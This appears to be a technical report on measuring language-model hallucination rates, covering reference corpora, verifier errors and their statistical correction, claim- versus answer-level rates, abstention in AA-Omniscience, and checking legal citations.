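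*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which also uses Wikipedia pages as its reference, acknowledges as a limitation of its method that the pages may lack information from the training data, so a correct claim can look unsupported. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by not counting a correct claim as a hallucination if it appears anywhere in the training data, even if the article used for the check omits it.

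Saeed and Razniewski's results suggest the objection matters. GPT-5-mini had no search tool, yet outside websites supported 57.6% of its claims about subjects with no Wikipedia page. Some of these claims may have been guesses or come from passing mentions on other Wikipedia pages, but many probably came from sources outside Wikipedia.

Searching the web as well would recover some of those claims. Bang and colleagues avoid this because checking against current web pages would show whether a claim is true now, not whether it matches what the model learned. They reduce the problem by choosing prompts from the more prominent half of their Wikipedia pages, where coverage should be better. Even so, without access to GPT-4o's training data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 29% is hallucination under the paper's definition.

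### Outdated entries

An outdated corpus entry can make a correct answer look wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated entries in the answer keys of five popular question sets released between 2017 and 2023. An answer key is a small corpus with one entry per question. The researchers selected questions whose answers change over time and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. Depending on the question set, between 24% and 64% of the key's answers to these questions were out of date. One 2023 set still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

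They then tested eight models. Depending on the model and question set, the old key marked up-to-date answers wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions. The range was 17% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2. An outdated reference can therefore penalise a model for answering with more recent facts.

These percentages apply only to questions whose answers change, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. Some answer keys may also have looked outdated because of web search errors. In a manual check, about one in ten of the "current" answers did not match the evidence found.

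Outdated documents supplied with a question can change a model's answer. BoolQ, one of the five sets, includes a passage with each question. A small Qwen model agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key when it didn't see the passages, but agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often when it did. A groundedness check would pass these outdated answers because it would compare them with the same passages.

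Outdated evidence is difficult to detect in a corpus without dates. The medical collection that Huang and colleagues used gives no publication dates for its passages, so they could not assess how current the evidence was.

### Wrong entries and conflicting sources

An error in the corpus can confirm a false claim. To estimate how common such errors are, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in Wikipedia that contradict something elsewhere in it. They sampled 700 facts from the November 2024 English Wikipedia. Their software flagged 44 as possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The software may have missed other contradictions, and it could not detect an error that Wikipedia repeats consistently.

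In one case, an article says that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker will support the 1515 date if it finds the article and reject it if it finds the table.

This also affects published test data. FEVEROUS is a set of claims that annotators labelled using Wikipedia, and the researchers found that 7.3% of its "supported" claims could equally have been labelled "refuted" with evidence from a different article. A checker that finds the conflicting article may lose points for a verdict that the corpus justifies. The 7.3% is a share of labels and doesn't show how much any model's score would change.

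A model that learned a wrong date from Wikipedia will repeat that date, and a check against Wikipedia will mark it correct. The share of a model's errors that the check misses for this reason could be much higher than the share of Wikipedia's facts that are wrong. If the model's errors were unrelated to Wikipedia's, wrong entries would rarely cause the check to miss them, because a false claim would match a wrong entry only by chance.

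Sources can also disagree even when none contains a simple mistake. HealthVer pairs health claims with evidence from scientific articles. After Huang and colleagues merged duplicates, 477 of its 1,851 claims, or 26%, had both supporting and refuting evidence. Many checkers stop at the first relevant passage, so their verdict on such a claim depends on which passage they find first.

Huang and colleagues instead gave conflicting evidence its own label, "ambiguous". They applied it to claims from medical answers, using a set of clinician-reviewed sentences chosen to include many errors. With their best search method, the checker labelled 7.1% of the claims refuted, 8.0% without evidence and 6.6% ambiguous. The hallucination rate is therefore 7.1% if only refuted claims count, 15.1% if claims without evidence also count, and 21.7% if ambiguous claims count too.

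## Finding the evidence and judging the claim

Even a complete, current corpus doesn't help if the checker misses or misreads the right passage. A search program can rank passages by the words they share with the claim, by similarity in meaning, or by both. The verifier then reads only the top results.

The right passage often ranks below the top result. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) searched scientific abstracts for sentences that annotators had marked as evidence for or against a claim. The top-ranked sentence was a marked sentence for 56% of the claims, and the top five included at least one for 94%.

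### Searching the web

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method from 2024, takes its evidence from Google. Once it has split an answer into self-contained claims, it drops any that seem irrelevant to the question and handles the rest one at a time:

1. A language model writes a search query for the claim.
2. A search service returns snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link.
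3. The model writes another query in light of those snippets. By default, there are five rounds of searching.
4. The model reads the snippets and decides whether they support the claim.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on 786 facts from model-written biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each fact, and SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them. FActScore, which checks facts against a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70.0%. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected this because Flaherty's page doesn't confirm it, although the film's page does.

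SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography, and many of its searches returned duplicate results. Zhao and colleagues' own method checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search for each fact that the page does not support. This method agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the facts, so searching five times for every claim may not be worth the time and money.

Snippets work fairly well for biographies, where one sentence is often enough to check a claim. They are less reliable when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long PDF, because the verifier doesn't read the full page. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from particle physics. An answer cited a 2016 review for the claim that certain leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, could contribute to a rare particle decay. The review does discuss this, but the snippets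 showed only that it was a general review of leptoquarks, so SAFE rejected the claim. A verifier could also accept a false claim if an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

### Reading the cited source

Fan and colleagues built a verifier that reads whole documents. They use it for HalluHard, a set of questions about law, medicine, research and programming in which models must usually cite a source for each factual claim. The language model GPT-5-mini plans the searches and stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times. In each round, the system downloads up to two web pages and one PDF. It cuts the text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. If GPT-5-mini still can't decide, the system passes the claim to a model that can browse the web itself.

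The existence check tests whether the cited source exists and the citation details are right. The support check tests whether the source contains what the answer attributes to it. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. For example, one answer cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. That claim fails the support check because the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

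To test the verifier, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the verdicts agreed:

| Comparison | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard verifier with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
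| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard verifier's lead over SAFE on the support check amounts to about seven claims, so it could easily change in a larger sample. Access to full text explains only part of the lead. In about half of the cases where the HalluHard verifier was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little context. In the rest, the two applied different standards for how closely a claim must match the source's wording.

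The students disagreed with each other for the same reason. The HalluHard verifier was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected one citation for giving the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. In a separate test on legal claims, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion does not state. A person who reviewed 100 of its legal verdicts agreed with 94% on whether the cited source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. The reviewer was approving or rejecting existing verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely.

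### Two kinds of verifier

Automatic verifiers are usually either trained entailment models or prompted language models. An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. These three probabilities add up to 1, and the third, "neutral", corresponds to "not addressed".

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, check claims with an entailment model that has 435 million parameters, nearly 20 times fewer than the language model that extracts the claims. They cut a source document into chunks of five different sizes, at most 31 in total, and check each claim against every chunk. A claim's score is its highest probability of support minus its highest probability of contradiction across all chunks.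 If one chunk gives 0.9 for support and another gives 0.2 for contradiction, and these are the highest values, the claim scores 0.7. If the model rates every chunk as mostly neutral toward the claim, the score is close to zero and the claim counts as unsupported.

A prompted language model takes instructions, a claim and usually several passages, and writes a verdict, often with a reason. It can combine facts from different passages, but *InteGround* (2025) reports that language models also tend to fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge, and that entailment models do so less. Filling gaps this way may not matter if the aim is to find false statements, but it's an error if the aim is to test whether an answer is grounded in the evidence.

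Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared an entailment model with three small language models by giving them the same five sentences for each claim. On SciFact, the entailment model judged 74.3% of the claims correctly, and the language models judged about 70% to 78% correctly. On CliniFact, a set of claims from clinical research, the language models scored 79% to 84%, but the entailment model scored only 27.0%.

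Much of that drop probably came from the rule for combining the five results, not from the entailment model. The rule compared only the probabilities of support and contradiction, ignoring neutral. In one case, 97% of the total was neutral, but the other 3% leaned slightly towards support, so the system answered "Support". The researchers had tuned the rule on SciFact claims that were all either supported or contradicted, whereas nearly two thirds of the CliniFact claims were neither.

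Entailment models can also give different results on the same text. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), four of them checked the same model-written biomedical evidence, and the share they classed as entailed ranged from 8% to 67%.

### Where the errors arise

A fact-checking system can reach a wrong verdict because it failed to find the evidence or because it misread it, and an accuracy score does not distinguish the two. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on a small Qwen model. About two thirds of the claims came from FEVER and a harder successor, both based on Wikipedia, and the rest were real-world claims.

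The first test made searching easy by using small collections that contained only the annotators' evidence. The system was wrong on 78 claims, 62 of which had reference evidence attached by annotators. The verifier had received all of that evidence for 56 of the 62. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving the results, because there was almost no evidence left to find.

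In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that the evidence refuted the claim, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic consistency rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

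Rules of this kind were a common source of error. For 33 claims, the system returned "not enough information" although it had complete evidence and the annotators had reached a definite verdict. The model itself had given no definite verdict on 15 of them, and a rule had replaced its verdict on the other 18. One rule, designed for claims about what somebody said, was applied to a claim about revenue that "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

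The researchers then repeated the test with full collections: more than 20 million Wikipedia passages, plus archived web pages for the real-world claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the set of claims. The table covers only errors on claims with reference evidence:

| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
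| The search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but left some out of the verifier's input | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to give a usable result | 4 | 2 |
| The verifier had complete evidence and was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The 20 may be too high because, for real-world claims in the full collections, evidence counted as complete if the verifier had a passage from every page the annotators had cited, even the wrong one. The contrast still shows that the 56 out of 62 depends on the search being easy, so it doesn't apply to fact-checking in general.

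The full Wikipedia also made it harder to recognise claims that the corpus does not address. Annotators had labelled 65 of the Wikipedia claims "not enough information". The system agreed on 49 of them with the small collections but on only 14 with the full one, and it called most of the others supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether any of the added pages justified those verdicts. If the pages did not, a similar verifier could miss many invented details.

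A larger model did not reliably solve these problems. When ten models read identical evidence, they answered "not enough information" for between 8% and 38% of the claims on which the annotators had reached a definite verdict. The small model from the main test had the lowest share. However, 20 of its 293 verdicts changed when the small-collection test was run again with identical inputs.

### "Unsupported" and "false" in the verifier's instructions

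A verifier can also read the evidence correctly but use a different definition of hallucination from the one the researchers intended. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small models each answer 300 questions from common test sets. A human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail.

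Seven language models then labelled the same 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support. Another counted only contradictions and false details. As in the footbridge example, the two definitions differ on true details that the reference leaves out. Only the first counts "cerulean" as a hallucination when the reference answer for the colour of the sky is just "Blue".

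By the annotator's labels, 44.6% of the answers were hallucinated. The paper's error counts give these results for some of the verifiers:

| Verifier | Definition | Hallucinated answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported | 99% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | False | 88% | 15% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported | 89% | 17% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False | 86% | 11% | 44% |
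| Llama-3-8B | False | 35% | 5% | 19% |
| Entailment model | Unsupported | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Changing the definition cut GPT-5.4's reported rate from 86% to 48% but barely affected Claude's. The first prompt told both models not to use outside knowledge, and Claude seems to have followed this instruction less literally, though the researchers did not establish why. The entailment model flagged almost everything because a reference answer of a few words can rarely support a whole sentence.

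Many of these false alarms would be correct verdicts in a study of groundedness. The human labels are also imperfect. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them, so a difference of a few points between verifiers means little.

### How verifier errors change the rate

Let *s* be the share of hallucinations that a verifier catches and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. If the true hallucination rate is *π*, the expected observed rate is

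*r = sπ + f(1 − π)*

The first term is the hallucinations that the verifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. The coverage formula has the same form, because a gap in the corpus is one cause of false alarms. For a verifier with *s* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the formula gives:

| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 34% |
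| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |

At a true hallucination rate of 5%, about two thirds of the claims the verifier flags are sound. The verifier's errors also make differences between models look smaller. A model that hallucinates six times as often as another (30% against 5%) appears to do so only about two and a half times as often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect verifier overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), here 50%, where *f* is the share of sound claims wrongly flagged and *s* is the share of hallucinations caught.

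A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can solve the formula for the true rate:

*π = (r − f) / (s − f)*

An observed 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, and an observed 34% becomes 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it also applies to medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires *s* to be larger than *f*, meaning that the verifier flags hallucinations more often than sound claims.

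The correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.25 points when *s* is 90% and *f* is 10%, but by five points when *s* is 60% and *f* is 40%.

A verifier that misses most hallucinations can make the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an automated transaction system. In one test, the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

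In practice, researchers have to estimate *s* and *f* from claims that people have labelled. If they use 100 hallucinated claims and 100 sound ones, the corrected 5% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula, however many claims the verifier checks. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty about *f*, so labelling more sound claims helps when hallucinations are rare.

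Using the human labels directly is sometimes better. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, estimating from the human votes alone would have been more precise than using the same number of votes to correct the judge.

### Measuring the errors in each field

The correction still works if the labelled claims contain more hallucinations than the claims under test, but *s* and *f* must be the same for both sets. Suppose a model hallucinates 5% of its claims in both law and medicine, and the verifier catches 90% of them in each. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the sound legal claims and 20% of the sound medical ones, it will flag 14% of all legal claims and 23.5% of all medical ones. Correcting the medical figure with the legal error rates would give about 17%, more than three times the true rate.

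Large differences of this kind are plausible, because the same entailment model and combining rule did much worse on CliniFact than on SciFact. Answer length matters too. With the "false" prompt, Valjakka and colleagues' three best model judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers with at least 96. A field that needs long answers could therefore have more verifier errors even if its facts are no harder to check.

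A checker's error rates can also change with the model under test. Gemma and Mistral answered the same questions, and GPT-5.4 checked both sets of answers with the same prompt. It wrongly flagged 9% of Gemma's sound answers but 27% of Mistral's. Its labels gave a hallucination rate of 59% for Mistral, compared with 51% from the annotator's labels. Correcting the 59% with the error rates measured on Gemma's answers would raise it to 65%, further from the annotator's figure.

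The human-labelled sample should resemble the claims under test as closely as possible. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing it with the same random procedure used for the data being measured, because a sample chosen for convenience may be easier to judge. To compare law with medicine, researchers would need a separate labelled sample from each field, and ideally from each model.

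## Turning verdicts into a hallucination rate

After a verifier has labelled every claim, a researcher must still decide what to count and what to divide it by. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) counted the same verdicts in several ways in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, and their results for one system include 1.5% and 20.1%.

They tested eight RAG systems on the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. Each system combined a search program, either BM25 (which matches words) or E5 (which matches meaning), with GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of two open models, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 had written the 317 questions and their reference answers from the text of the law, and a legal expert had checked them. An automatic checker split each system's answers into claims and judged each claim.

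The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Das and colleagues also report a strict version of each, which counts only contradicted claims. These are the ordinary rates for the 149 GDPR questions:

| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
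| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + Llama3 | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 + Llama3 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

Three systems have the same answer-level rate of 20.1% (30 of 149 answers), although their claim-level rates range from 1.5% to 3.4%. BM25 with GPT-4 has the second-lowest claim-level rate but only the sixth-lowest answer-level rate, just behind BM25 with the much weaker Llama3.

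Someone who plans to check every claim can use the claim-level rate to estimate how many will fail, but someone who will rely on the whole answer needs the answer-level rate. A legal test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also scores each piece of work as a whole, giving no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, even when it meets every other criterion. The 17% to 33% that other researchers found for commercial legal tools is also a share of answers, so it should be compared with the 20.1%, not the 1.5%.

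### Clustering and length

Suppose every claim has the same chance *h* of being hallucinated, whatever happens to the other claims. An answer with *n* claims then contains at least one hallucination with probability

*1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*

For BM25 with GPT-5, *h* is 1.5% and *n* is about 18, which gives about 24%. The same *h* would give 7% for answers of five claims and 53% for answers of 50.

The observed answer-level rate is 20.1%, lower than 24%, because hallucinated claims tend to occur in the same answers. The system's 30 faulty answers contained 51 hallucinated claims: 15 had one, 11 had two, three had three and one had five. If each claim had been in a different answer, the answer-level rate would have been 34%. If the claims had filled only three answers of average length, it would have been 2%. The claim-level rate could be about the same in all these cases.

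Comparing 20.1% with 24% understates the clustering. The published 1.5% is an average of each answer's rate, so an answer with three claims has as much weight as one with 40. Pooling all the claims gives 51 hallucinated out of about 2,670, or 1.9%, which raises the formula's prediction to 29%. Answers also vary a lot in length, which lowers the prediction to roughly 27%. Clustering accounts for the gap of about seven points between 27% and 20.1%. One misread article of the law could produce several bad claims in the same answer, and so could a splitter that repeats a single mistake in overlapping claims, as in the John Nash biography.

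Length can also hide a change in accuracy. To see whether their results held on other questions, Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 142 questions that a legal expert had written by hand, half of them about the GDPR. BM25 with GPT-5 gave much shorter answers to these:

| GDPR questions | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 149 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
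| Expert's 71 | 5.2 | 7.2% | 22.5% |

The claim-level rate is almost five times as high on the expert's questions, but the answer-level rate is nearly the same because each answer contains fewer claims. On the civil code, both rates rose, from 1.2% to 11.8% of claims and from 8.3% to 33.8% of answers.

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over to the expert's new questions. The broad pattern did, since the Llama3 systems again did worst or tied for second worst, but the best system changed. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest answer-level rates, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code.

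A system can also lower its claim-level rate without correcting anything. If one claim in a five-claim answer is hallucinated, the rate for that answer is 20%. Adding 15 correct but obvious claims lowers it to 5%, while the answer-level rate stays the same. A system can lower its answer-level rate by making fewer claims, even if it leaves out something the user needed.

### Question type and user type

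An overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. The original 317 included 268 general research questions, 33 requests for a specific fact, and 13 questions with a false premise. The other three, about a particular jurisdiction or date, were too few to analyse. One false-premise question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement.

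On the five false-premise questions about the civil code, BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated in every answer and BM25 with GPT-5 in none. With only five questions, one answer changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR in the expert's set are better evidence. All six systems had their highest answer-level hallucination rate on those questions, from 11.5% for E5 with GPT-4 to 53.9% for BM25 with Llama3. On the civil code, false-premise questions were the hardest type for only two of the six.

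The search program sometimes mattered as much as the type of question. On the 24 questions that asked for a specific fact from the civil code, Mixtral hallucinated in 75% of its answers with BM25 and in none with E5.

Each of the original questions was also written to suit a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen. Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly difficult, but their figures support this only for some systems. Across eight systems and two bodies of law, citizens' questions had a lower answer-level rate than experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons. Some of the exceptions were very large. For BM25 with Llama3 on the civil code, the rate was 80.0% for citizens' questions and 26.2% for experts' questions.

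Switching the unit from claims to answers can reverse a comparison between groups of users. For the same system on the GDPR, answers to citizens' questions had the highest claim-level rate of the three groups (4.9%, against 4.3% for experts) but the lowest answer-level rate (20.0%, against 30.8%). Shorter answers to citizens' simpler questions could explain this, but the study does not break down answer length by type of user.

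### Contradicted claims and the choice of reference

A contradicted claim is also an unsupported one, so the strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary rate. On the civil code, however, five of the eight systems have a higher strict claim-level rate:

| System | Claims, ordinary | Claims, strict | Answers, ordinary | Answers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
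| BM25 + GPT-4 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 4.7% | 6.8% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

Verifier errors alone can't produce this pattern, because any claim labelled "contradicted", rightly or wrongly, would count towards both rates.

The two rates probably use different references. The ordinary claim-level figures are identical to those in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), in which the same three researchers introduced the questions. That paper takes its definition from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which counts a claim as a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. A claim that contradicts the reference answer is therefore not counted if even one passage supports it. Das and colleagues do not state which text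 they used for the strict rate. If they used the reference answer alone, such a claim would raise the strict rate but not the ordinary one.

The two rates therefore can't be subtracted from each other. Das and colleagues do subtract them, and treat a large gap as a sign that most of a system's hallucinations are unsupported rather than contradicted.

The strict rate is also less reliable. The benchmark paper compared labels from RefChecker, the tool that produced the verdicts, with those of a legal expert. Among 453 valid claims about the GDPR, the expert found seven contradictions. The published precision and recall imply that RefChecker flagged about 38 claims as contradicted and correctly identified one of the seven. On the civil code, it flagged 33 claims and correctly identified eight of the 24 real contradictions.

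The choice of reference affects the ordinary rate even more. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the benchmark paper's figures divide the claims into three groups:

| Support for the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The reference answer supports it | 49.6% |
| Only a retrieved passage supports it | 48.9% |
| Neither supports it | 1.5% |

If claims were checked only against the reference answer, the hallucination rate would be 50.4%. Ru and colleagues also treat the middle group as errors, but report them under "noise sensitivity" because they reason that the model picked up something irrelevant or misleading from the passages. Some of those claims are probably true details that the reference answer omits. Others may apply a real provision to the wrong situation, and the 1.5% does not include them.

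### Abstention and the denominator

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, so a hallucination rate also depends on how refusals are counted. FActScore excludes them. Das and colleagues' counts of answers with and without hallucinated claims add up to the total number of questions, so a refusal that made no claims would count as an answer without hallucinations.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a widely used test, handles abstention differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues gave models short factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. They gave the models no search tool and told them that admitting they did not know was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

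Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the number of answers in each of these categories, in that order. The test's hallucination rate is

*i / (p + i + a)*

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong.

A second measure, now called the net score, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, or 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). A reader can work out how many answers were wrong from the net score and one other figure.

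The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If it answered *c* questions out of 100 correctly, it got 0.11 × (100 − *c*) wrong, so

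*c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54*

This gives about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The table divides each model's wrong answers by three different denominators:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 5% |
| Answers marked correct or incorrect | 24% | 7% |
| Questions not answered correctly (the test's hallucination rate) | 69% | 11% |

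Gemini does better on all three, but Claude answers about nine more questions in every 100 correctly. Users who can easily spot wrong answers may prefer Claude, while those who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may prefer Gemini.

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher hallucination rate without giving more wrong answers. On the original 6,000 questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. For the far stronger Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Both models gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Haiku's rate was lower because its wrong answers were divided by the 84 questions it had not answered correctly, while Fable's were divided by 35.

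The same effect can exaggerate a change between versions. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, but wrong answers per 100 questions rose only from 22.0 to 23.8. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score stayed level.

At the other extreme, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though no model they tested declined more than 58% of the questions.

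The grading rules also determine what counts as a wrong answer or an abstention. If the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect. If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but names two people it could have been, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though one of the names is right.

AA-Omniscience uses questions with one short answer each instead of checking claims in free text, so nobody has to split the answers into claims, and their length hardly matters. A long answer can cover some facts and leave out others that the model hasn't learned. These omissions are a kind of abstention, but they aren't counted in any denominator.

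The questions are also deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, and the current version drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis notes that most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not become worse. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same version of the test, but they do not measure how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

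### What a published rate has to state

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% is a share of the difficult questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false or show that 4.2% was wrong.

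To make a rate readable, a study has to state:

- the unit it counts, such as claims, answers or set questions
- the denominator, and whether the rate pools all claims or averages the answers' own rates
- the reference, and whether a claim counts as hallucinated when the reference is silent
- how many questions the model declined, and where those questions went in the calculation
- how long the answers were, preferably as the average number of claims and how much it varied

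Three sentences are enough to report the result for BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR readably. The system answered 149 questions, with an average of 18 claims per answer and a standard deviation of 12. Thirty answers (20.1%) contained at least one claim that neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported, and 51 of about 2,670 claims (1.9%) were unsupported in this way. Refusals that made no claims counted as answers without hallucinations.

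## Checking legal citations against case databases

A citation in an American court filing is easier to check than most claims because it includes the volume and page where the decision appears. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show what the law is, so citing an invented case misrepresents the law. The best-known incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their brief relied on at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material.

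### The parts of a citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, explain the format with this example: *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). A checker can use each part differently:

| Part | In the example | Use in a check |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Aves v. Shah* | Compare it with the name in the database |
| Reporter citation | 997 F.2d 762 | Look up the case that starts on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a series of federal appeals decisions |
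| Pinpoint page, or "pincite" | 767 | Find the passage that the lawyer relies on |
| Court and year | 10th Cir. 1993 | Compare them with the database |

Some decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers often cite these by an identifier from a commercial database, such as "2006 WL 644442", where WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription service.

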